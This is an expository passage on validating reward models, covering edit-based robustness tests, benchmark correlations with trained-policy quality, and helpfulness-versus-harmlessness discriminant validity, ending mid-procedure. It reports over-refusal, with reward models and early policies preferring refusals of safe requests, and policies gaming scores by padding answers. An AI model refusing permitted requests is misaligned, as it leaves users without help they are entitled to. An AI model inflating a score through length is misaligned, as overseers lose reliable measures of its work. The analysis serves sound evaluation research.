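The last row compares a gap because the edit changes the prompt, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable. In the other rows, the office should include harmful edits that lengthen the answer as well as ones that shorten it. If every harmful edit made the answer shorter, a model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would pass.

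Three housing advisers see both versions in random order, without knowing which is the original, and say which would help the tenant more or that there is no difference. The office takes the majority answer and drops any pair where that answer disagrees with the intended direction. It also drops a whole kind of edit if the advisers agree less than 75 percent of the time.

In the study of judges, nearly all the discarded neutral edits belonged to the two kinds that failed outright, so a pilot is worth running. The office might try 40 pairs of each kind, then make 120 more of each kind that passes and expect to keep about 100. With 100 pairs from different questions, a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If all nine kinds pass, the total is 1,440 pairs and 4,320 judgements. If several edits share one original answer, the uncertainty calculation has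 to treat them as a group.

Almost any edit will move a continuous score a little, so the office needs a margin below which it ignores changes. It can set this margin from the neutral edits in the pilot. Suppose 95 percent of them move the score by less than 0.4, a gap that corresponds to a predicted 60 percent preference for the higher-scoring text. The margin is then 0.4. In the main test, invariance is the share of neutral edits that move the score by less than the margin, and sensitivity is the share of harmful edits that lower it, or repairs that raise it, by at least the margin. For the user's-belief edit, the office checks whether the correct answer's lead shrinks by at least the margin. A model whose scores move more under neutral edits gets a wider margin, which makes the sensitivity test harder to pass. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so for that use the office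 should also report how often the better version scores higher by any amount.

For each kind of edit, the office should report both measures with their margins of error, the advisers' agreement and the edits that it dropped. It should report the average change in score as well as the rate. If padding always adds 0.2, every padded answer passes the invariance test, yet the model still scores padded answers higher. The office should also run a length-only predictor on the test to check that it can't pick the better version much more than half the time.

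A failed edit doesn't by itself show that the model ranks real answers differently from people. *RewardExplainer* (2026) calls a feature a potential bias only if the model's preference conflicts with a human one and edits in both directions confirm that the feature moves the score. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it misses any bias that the human labellers share, which could include most of the bias related to length. The advisers' verdicts on the edited pairs are a better guide to shared biases, because the advisers compare two versions of one answer and can see what the extra words add. If the wrong deadline lowers the score in only 30 percent of cases, the office shouldn't use the model to choose between two complete answers, however well it predicts the advisers' preferences on held-out pairs.

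## Comparing the score with outside standards

The housing office's edits show only whether a score falls when someone spoils an answer. To find out whether the score picks the better of two answers written independently, or whether a chatbot trained on it improves, the office has to compare the scores with a criterion outside the reward model. Most published evaluations of reward models report this kind of evidence, called criterion evidence.

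Developers mainly compare a reward model's scores with three criteria: people's votes, answers that a program can check, and the quality of a policy after training. All three can be wrong. Voters may favor a confident tone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that unit tests are incomplete and that automatic checks of mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps, so a faulty program or a flawed solution can pass. Developers also judge trained policies by votes or tests, so the third criterion has the same faults. A disagreement between a reward model and its criterion therefore doesn't show which is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

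### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its pairs of chosen and rejected responses cover chat, reasoning and safety. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes a later benchmark, RMB, as broader, with 49 real-world scenarios. The best reward models soon scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. *Think Twice* (2025) lists three reward models that scored between 92.0 and 93.8 on RewardBench but between 60 and 70 on RMB.

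*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25 percent instead of the original's 50. About 70 percent of the prompts are real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier tests.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1, in Malik and colleagues' results, which cover models up to 2025. The table gives its score in each domain.

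| Domain | Prompts | Where the correct label comes from | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 |
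| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers wrote questions with several correct answers | 81.2 |

Some labels in these domains are more reliable than others. A program can check whether a response contains the letter u, but in the factuality domain, a reward model scores higher if it shares the two language models' misconceptions. The average also depends on how the domains are weighted. Malik and colleagues weight all six equally, although Focus has nearly five times as many prompts as Ties. Weighting every prompt equally would raise the top score to about 89.

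### Preference Proxy Evaluations

A developer choosing a reward model mostly wants to know how good the trained policy will be. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained policies with different reward models, had the public judge the results, and looked for cheaper measurements that would have predicted those judgments. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (ICLR 2025), has 12 metrics and 12 domains.

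Seven of the metrics use 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena, comparing responses from 20 chatbots. The simplest is accuracy, the share of votes in which the reward model prefers the same response as the voter. Others compare judgments of whole chatbots. For example, a rank correlation compares the voters' ranking of the 20 chatbots with the ranking derived from the reward model's preferences. The researchers calculated these metrics for seven categories of prompt.

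The other five metrics use 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one chatbot, and a program checks whether each is correct. One metric measures how often the reward model scores the correct response higher in pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Another measures how often the response it scores highest is correct as the number of responses to choose from grows. A crude scorer based on length got 46 percent of the pairs right, so scoring long answers higher doesn't help here.

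For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models. Each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote all the responses. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the chosen responses. The nine resulting policies differed only in the reward model used to pick the training pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies with one another and with unaltered Llama models, without knowing which was which.

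The best policy scored 1216 and the starting model 1178, which on the usual Elo scale means an expected win rate of about 55 percent. Four of the nine policies, trained on the preferences of four popular reward models, scored slightly below the starting model but within the margin of error, so voters detected no improvement from that training.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Accuracy on checkable answers was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most useful of those five domains. The rank correlations were almost unrelated to the results. A reward model can rank 20 chatbots correctly by averaging over thousands of responses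 and still be poor at choosing between two individual responses.

*Think Twice* gives RewardBench scores for five of the nine reward models. These scores correlated negatively with the votes for the policies trained with those models.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Trained policy's score from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
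| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |

The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score in the table produced the only policy that beat the starting model. But Frick and colleagues deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the range of scores is narrow. The table is good evidence that a few points at the top of RewardBench don't matter, but it does little to show that a higher score is harmful.

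The 0.77 correlation needs similar caution because it rests on nine reward models, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the best of 74 correlations (seven metrics in seven categories, plus five metrics in five domains). With nine data points, one in twenty correlations would fall beyond 0.67 in either direction by chance alone. Voters on the same site supplied both the predictor and the outcome, and they may share a taste for a certain style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the results for style, the correlations with human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with metrics based on checkable answers did not change. They used one starting model and one training method, and they warn that other methods may need different things from a reward model.

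### How well accuracy predicts elsewhere

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests. This is much stronger evidence than nine models can provide. However, the 113 models ranged widely in quality, and it is easier to predict differences between bad and good reward models than between good and slightly better ones.

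They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained. The policies were much worse when the reward model and the policy had been built from different language models, even if the reward model was among the highest scorers. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

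Other reported correlations are weaker still. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one set of human preferences correlated only 0.37 with results after training. The reward models' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, too narrow a range to predict much. A score that also considered the reasons the reward models wrote for their verdicts correlated 0.95, but this is the paper's own metric and other researchers should test it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and lower ones for two alternatives.

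Developers have noticed the same problem. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that reward-model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well models trained with those reward models performed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean better results after training. One of its smaller reward models led the policy to write increasingly long answers.

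### Two reward models that are right 80 percent of the time

Suppose the housing office has five answers to a question about damp, and its advisers rate them 9, 7, 4, 3 and 2 out of 10. Call the answers A to E, from best to worst. They form ten pairs. One reward model ranks the answers A, B, D, E, C and gets two pairs wrong, because it puts C below D and E. Another ranks them C, A, B, D, E and also gets two pairs wrong, because it puts C above A and B.

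Both reward models have an accuracy of 80 percent. But if the office shows tenants the top-scoring answer, tenants get A, rated 9, with the first model and C, rated 4, with the second. Using the second model is therefore worse than picking an answer at random, which would give an average rating of 5. Training could make this weakness more important, because once a policy has learned to avoid answers like D and E, only the pairs among A, B and C matter, and the second model gets just one of those three right.

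Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found differences of this kind in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, using an artificial setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. For each of the 90 combinations, they divided the improvement in true reward from optimizing the proxy by the improvement from optimizing the true reward itself. A result of 1 means that optimizing the proxy improved the true reward as much as optimizing it directly.

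The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs contained a high-ranked response and a middling one, which fits the damp example. For best-of-n, pairs with a middling and a low-ranked response predicted better. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the gentler optimization in best-of-n, so which quality range a developer should test depends on how hard they plan to optimize. They also found that, for the same total number of responses, a test set usually predicts better with more responses per prompt than with more prompts.

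These reward models all started from the same language model and differed only in random label errors. Real reward models can share systematic errors with the people who judge them, and the experiment can't show what happens then.

Shang and colleagues explain theoretically why errors of the same size can have different effects. In the simplest version of their theory, training pushes a response up at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 1 percent of the time. The correct rewards are 0.2 for the mediocre answer, 1 for the best, and 0 for all others, so the average is 0.11. The push is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.89 ≈ 0.009 for the best. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre answer five times as fast and can get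 stuck there for a long time.

A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would no longer pull the policy toward it, so the mistake could speed up learning. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. These measures usually predicted results after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak. The theory assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a real language model.

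### Agreement across prompts, choice within a prompt

Some developers check an automated judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The judge, GPT-5, scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. But using the judge to pick the best of the four responses achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

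The judge's scores agreed with the reference labels mostly because some prompts got worse responses from every system, and the judge scored those responses lower. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variation in the reference labels. The choice is between responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the data raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

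Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. In a test with pairs, direct comparison achieved 61.2 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21.1 percent, though some pairs were very easy. With four responses and a fixed budget, it did worse than scoring each response separately.

Trained reward models rarely produce ties, so that part of the result may not carry over to them. The criterion is also uncertain, because *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data and names GPT-5 as the source of the reference scores. If the data are the same, the judge and the criterion are the same model, and the low figures partly reflect that model's inconsistency. The arithmetic holds either way, so a developer who plans to select within prompts should measure agreement within prompts.

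### Is prediction enough?

All these problems can be remedied without defining helpfulness. A developer can test more reward models, test them on responses as good as those the policy will write, and measure the improvement from selection directly. So perhaps a reward model is just a predictor and should be judged by its predictions. Frick and colleagues write that, in principle, only the performance of the trained model matters. Cronbach and Meehl would partly agree, since their test X needed no interpretation when people used it only to predict sweating. Checking predictions also exposes failures that careful reasoning could miss. Researchers needed a training run and thousands of votes to discover that four well-regarded reward models brought Llama no measurable benefit.

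I think this case is convincing for a developer who is choosing a reward model for one training setup and can check the result against a criterion they trust. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence.

If one reward model agrees better with voters and another with correct answers, someone has to decide what the score is for, because a developer can't tell from predictive accuracy alone which criterion to trust.

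Predictions can also fail when the setup changes, as Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and the policy came from different language models. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a rule for converting a judge's scores into reference scores on one policy's responses. The rule held for three other policies but overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking a small sample of reference labels for every new policy. They also warn of the surrogate paradox, in which a score correlates with the outcome people care about, but a new policy raises the score and makes the outcome worse. For example, if a score rises with length, a policy could raise it by padding its answers. Scoring an answer before and after adding padding would reveal this problem, while a correlation from past data would not.

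A good average prediction also provides little evidence about rare failures or qualities the criterion leaves out. Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from their vote data and unsafe prompts from their training data. Their correlation of 0.77 therefore reflects how much people like a chatbot's answers to ordinary requests, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a reward score tracks harmlessness.

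## Telling helpfulness scores apart from harmlessness scores

A reward model that predicts votes on answers to ordinary requests may be useless for recognizing harmful answers, so some developers also train a model to score harmlessness. But both scores might mostly reflect how fluent and complete an answer is. A developer who wants to rely on the harmlessness score as a safeguard needs discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the two scores measure different properties.

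### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how to collect this evidence. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. They need the second method because every test score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. If two traits measured by the same procedure correlate highly, the traits may be related, or the procedure may be affecting both scores in the same way.

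In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test was unreliable, which explains some of the gap, but the children also seem to have had one general opinion of each classmate. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

The matrix below has two traits, helpfulness and harmlessness, and two methods, reward scores and human ratings. The numbers are invented for illustration, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

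| | Reward score: helpful | Reward score: harmless | Human rating: helpful | Human rating: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score: helpful | (0.90) | | | |
| Reward score: harmless | 0.71 | (0.88) | | |
| Human rating: helpful | 0.62 | 0.45 | (0.70) | |
| Human rating: harmless | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.30 | (0.65) |

Campbell and Fiske have four criteria. The first concerns convergent evidence and the others discriminant evidence.

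1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate substantially. The two helpfulness measures correlate 0.62 and the two harmlessness measures 0.58, so the matrix passes.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods. They are, since the latter are 0.45 and 0.41.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The human ratings pass, at 0.30, but the reward scores fail, at 0.71.
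4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever method measures them. Two traits have only one relationship, so a proper check needs a third trait, such as honesty.

The helpfulness score agrees more with the harmlessness score (0.71) than with people's ratings of helpfulness. People see only a weak relationship between the two traits in these responses, so that relationship probably doesn't explain why the scores agree so closely. More likely, both reward models give higher scores to responses that seem good in general.

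Campbell and Fiske gauge the effect of a shared method by comparing the correlations between different traits within a method and across methods. Here the correlation is 0.71 within the reward scores, and 0.45 and 0.41 across methods. This comparison assumes that all the measures are about equally reliable, but the human ratings are noisier. After correction for attenuation, the two reward scores correlate 0.80, and the same-trait correlations across methods are 0.78 and 0.77. The scores now fail the third criterion so narrowly that sampling error could account for it. But the correlations between different traits across methods rise only to 0.57 and 0.54, which is still good reason to suspect that a general-quality factor is shared by the two reward scores.

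Unreliability can also make two measures look more distinct than they are. Suppose that in another dataset, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlate 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.65. Measures this noisy could not correlate above 0.67 even if they measured the same thing. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.89. Marsh and colleagues have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to use latent correlations, which statistical models estimate between the underlying traits rather than the observed scores.

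The methods also need to be reasonably independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. If a reward model's scores agree with ratings from the people who labelled its training data, that is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. A developer would learn more from new raters, and more still from a different kind of measure, such as whether users completed their task.

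### When several scores share one factor

The same problem can affect reward models that score several attributes and language models that grade an answer on several criteria. If five attribute scores all correlate 0.9 with one another, a single factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92 percent, of their variance. This is called factor collapse, and it means that scores with different labels behave almost like one score. Changing the weights on the five attributes would barely change the ranking of most answers, so a developer who doubled the weight on harmlessness might get almost no extra protection.

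Good answers are often good in several ways, so high correlations between scores for different traits don't prove a halo effect. For example, Chen and colleagues' participants tended to give models that seemed strong on one attribute high marks on the others. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 study of halo effects in which each rater can count as a separate method. Two raters' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one rater's scores for two different traits, but the ratings generally failed this test. A developer could run the same test on automated judges by having several unrelated language models grade the same answers on the same criteria.

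It is easiest to detect whether helpfulness and harmlessness scores both track general answer quality on requests where the two should move in opposite directions. If someone asks how to forge a landlord's signature, a fuller answer should get a lower harmlessness score. If the harmlessness score instead rises with fluency and detail on such requests, it is failing where the developer most needs it.

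### What correlation to expect

The expected correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the kind of request. On ordinary requests, they often rise together. For example, telling a tenant that she has 40 days to reply when she has 14 is both unhelpful and harmful. On harmful requests, one tends to fall as the other rises, at least if "helpful" means doing what the user asked.

| Request | Expected relationship | Warning sign in the scores |
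|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a question about a notice period | Positive | A correlation close to the highest their reliabilities allow |
| Harmful, such as help forging a signature | Negative | A positive correlation, or none |
| Harmless but alarming in its wording, such as how to kill mould | Close to zero, since every sensible answer is safe | A negative correlation, with full answers scored as harmful |

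Pooling ordinary and harmful requests hides the difference in how helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate. Suppose the correlation across responses to the same prompt is 0.5 for ordinary requests and −0.5 for harmful ones, and the scores vary equally in both groups. An even mix gives a pooled correlation of zero, while a mix with 90 percent ordinary requests gives 0.4. The developer should compute a separate correlation for each group, using score differences between responses to the same prompt, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts.

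A negative correlation therefore doesn't by itself mean the scores have failed, and zero is not the target. Campbell and Fiske warn that a zero correlation can result when a negative correlation between traits cancels a positive one between methods. For instance, suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1 on harmful requests and correlate at −0.5. If both reward scores also contain the same general-quality term, with a variance of 0.5, the two effects cancel and the scores look independent, even though a third of the variance in each comes from general quality.

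### Models trained on one objective

Bai and colleagues provided the first evidence of how the two objectives interact in reward models. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Models trained on only one objective did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other objective would have been right about half the time, so these models had learned preferences that often favored the wrong response when judged on that objective.

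Mixed training worked much better, especially for large models. Weighting the harmlessness comparisons ten times as heavily lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly. The conflict seems specific to these two objectives, since adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce large models' performance.

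Models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels can do well on both, which would be impossible if the two were simply opposites. The two sets of labels are therefore largely compatible once a model takes the request into account. But this doesn't show how much of the below-chance result comes from the constructs and how much from the way Bai and colleagues collected the data.

The two datasets differ in method as well as trait. For helpfulness, workers asked for ordinary help and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant and chose the worse response. Because each trait has its own method, the data lack half of the trait-method combinations needed for Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix.

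The helpfulness-trained models probably did poorly on harmlessness because the two goals really do conflict. These models had learned to prefer responses that did what the user asked, and users in the harmlessness data often asked for something harmful. The harmlessness-trained models' poor performance on helpfulness probably owes more to how the data was collected. Each conversation continued from the response the worker had chosen as more harmful, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. A model could do well by preferring anything that resembled a refusal, and it had no way to learn from the data when a refusal was a mistake.

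Bai and colleagues largely agree with this diagnosis. They wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful, or even talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But models trained on their comparisons learned what to avoid and got little guidance about the best responses. The researchers recommended that other developers have workers choose the better response instead. However, some workers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful reply.

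### Fifty-four small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) revisited the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness using Bai and colleagues' published data, which developers have used to train more than 500 public reward models. They trained each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and both combined. They ran each training setup three times and tested the resulting 54 reward models on three public benchmarks.

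Mixed training reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons, mainly for the smaller models. The smallest SmolLM2 model was right 70.3 percent of the time when trained and tested on helpfulness, 70.6 percent on harmlessness, and 64.4 percent on the two combined. The largest scored 74.5, 73.8 and 73.2 percent. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models handle the mixture better.

The table gives average accuracies on some of the benchmark tests that compare two responses, where guessing would score 50 percent. AlpacaEval Hard has ordinary instructions. In the LLMBar sets below, the worse response is designed to look helpful, for example by following a similar but different instruction. XSTest mixes requests that a model should refuse with requests that only sound dangerous.

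| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, similar instructions | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, instructions by GPT-4 | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| LLMBar, outputs by GPT-4 | 40.7% | 63.7% | 43.4% |
| LLMBar, written by hand | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
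| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Surprisingly, the harmlessness-trained models clearly beat the helpfulness-trained ones on the four LLMBar rows, which test helpfulness. The helpfulness-trained models scored below chance. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

A simpler explanation is that harmlessness training taught the models to give lower scores to responses that look helpful. Reversing every choice made by the helpfulness-trained models would give 77, 77, 59 and 79 percent accuracy on the LLMBar sets, which is roughly as good as the harmlessness-trained models or better. The same rule would get only 4 percent on AlpacaEval Hard, where the response that looks better usually is better, and the harmlessness-trained models also did badly there. Success on LLMBar is therefore weak evidence that these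 models had learned to recognize helpfulness.

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much of the single-objective models' behavior the mixed model kept. Of the cases that at least one of the two single-objective models got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 57 percent on helpfulness tests and 62 percent on harmlessness tests. But when the two single-objective models tend to make opposite choices, one of them is almost always right, so this measure is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. For refusals of dangerous requests, for example, the two figures are 43 and 42 percent.

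Tanwar and Atanasova found the 10 percent of neurons most active on each objective's data and set their activations to zero. This lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points on average in the harmlessness-trained models, and accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7 points in the helpfulness-trained models.

Accuracy on the other objective often rose, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as a sign that the neurons suppress that objective. But nearly all the large changes moved accuracy toward chance. After the harmlessness neurons were removed from the harmlessness-trained models, accuracy on XSTest fell from 99 to 71 percent for requests they should refuse and rose from 6 to 33 percent for those they should answer. Weakening a strong preference for refusals would produce both changes, and Tanwar and Atanasova found that the models' scores moved closer to zero.

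Their evidence about shared neurons is more informative. The neurons important to each objective overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for neurons drawn at random in the same proportions from each layer. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Removing the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by about a point at most.

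Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if activations from the two models changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and 0.38 for random neurons. This suggests that the two objectives use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests, the score for the shared neurons was only −0.04, so the evidence for conflict comes mainly from the eight harmlessness tests.

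The study describes the conflict in much more detail than Bai and colleagues could, but it can't show where the conflict comes from. All 36 models trained wholly or partly on harmlessness learned it from comparisons in which workers chose the worse response. The models are also small, and the largest lost little accuracy from mixed training.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining requests that are safe to answer. Suppose a tenant asks what kills black mould in a bathroom. One response refuses to discuss killing, and another explains how to clean the mould and ventilate the room. Both are harmless, so they should get about the same score if the score measures only harmlessness. If the refusal gets a much higher score, the score is measuring something else.

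The XSTest results in the table show this failure. When a request only sounded dangerous, the harmlessness-trained models scored the proper answer above the refusal in just 5.8 percent of pairs. A model that had simply never learned to value helpfulness would be indifferent between two harmless responses and right about half the time, so 5.8 percent shows an active preference for refusing.

The harmlessness-trained models scored 98.7 percent on requests that should be refused, but a rule that always preferred the refusal would score 100 percent on those requests and zero on the others, for an average of 50. The harmlessness-trained models averaged 52 percent, and the helpfulness-trained models, which mostly preferred to comply, averaged 51. The mixed models averaged 75 percent, and the largest averaged 83. They did worse on each half of the test than the models trained for that half, but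 only they could reliably tell the two kinds of request apart.

This is a discriminant failure because harmlessness has become hard to distinguish from unwillingness to help. Bai and colleagues also saw over-refusal in their early policies, many of which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, and partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts.

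A developer who tests only requests that deserve a refusal can easily miss over-refusal. The housing office should pair each of those requests with a safe one that uses similar words, and report accuracy separately for the two groups. It should also include cases where refusing does more harm than answering. If a tenant smells gas, an assistant that won't tell her what to do may put her in danger.

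### Labelling the same answers twice

Bai and colleagues labelled different conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their data can't show how the two labels relate in the same response. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both labels for the same pairs of responses. Their annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

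When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. If annotators give only one overall label, each has to decide individually which quality matters more. Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed 69.00 and 66.53 percent of the time on the two separate labels, but only 61.65 percent of the time on one overall label. This modest gap is consistent with people weighing the two qualities differently.

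Annotators could agree closely on both labels even if they ranked responses by general quality both times, so higher agreement doesn't by itself show that they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A developer should also report how often the two rankings conflict for each kind of request, which is easy to check when every pair has both labels.

Dai and colleagues trained two models on these labels. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. The cost model learns from the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings, treating zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cost of 1.1 therefore means a 75 percent predicted chance that annotators would call the response unsafe. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, the cost score has a zero point with the same intended meaning for every prompt.

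The two scores are also used differently in training, which aims to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Dai and colleagues adjust the penalty for harm during training, so they don't have to decide in advance how much helpfulness to trade for less harm. This way, a response that is already safe needs no further credit for being evasive. But averages can hide rare failures, because many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones.

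Separate testing is useful even for a model that gives only one score. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models and language models acting as judges on 37 kinds of ordinary request and 12 kinds of harmful request. In one test, each model had to rank the best response above all the others in a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness, with 70.5 percent, but 12th on harmlessness, with 51.8 percent. The reward model Starling-RM-34B came second on harmlessness and about 11th on helpfulness. A developer who chose either model for its better score would get a mediocre judge of the other quality.

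Across all 19 models, the helpfulness and harmlessness results have a correlation of about 0.8, because weak models tend to be weak at both. Among the ten models with the highest overall averages, the correlation is about −0.7, partly because a model with a poor result on one quality can make the top ten only with a good result on the other. The rankings therefore don't show that reward models generally have to give up one quality for the other.

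RMB's harmlessness test also covers more than whether a response refuses. In some pairs, both responses are harmless but one is better. For example, a request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a response to someone who mentions self-harm should also show care. GPT-4 labeled the pairs, and people agreed with its labels on 78.0 percent of a sample of the harmlessness pairs. The figure was 89.1 percent for RewardBench, which considers only whether a response is harmful or a refusal. Agreement is easier to reach on that narrower question, but a reward model that does well only on it may just be detecting refusals.

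### A falsification test for discriminant validity

A developer using a correlation matrix has to judge how high a correlation is too high. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test. The developer names one outcome the score should predict and another it should not mainly predict. The score passes if it predicts the intended outcome significantly better than the other. A passing score can still predict the other outcome to some extent, because the two may be related.

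The housing office could use this test to find out whether its harmlessness score actually measures refusal. It would collect pairs of answers in which one answer refuses and the other doesn't. The intended outcome is independent safety experts' judgement of which answer is less likely to cause harm, and the other outcome is which answer refuses. The pairs must include many in which the refusal is the more harmful answer, as with the smell of gas, because no test could separate the two outcomes if they always matched.

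The office then goes through four steps.

1. It puts the two answers in each pair in random order and calculates the difference between their harmlessness scores.
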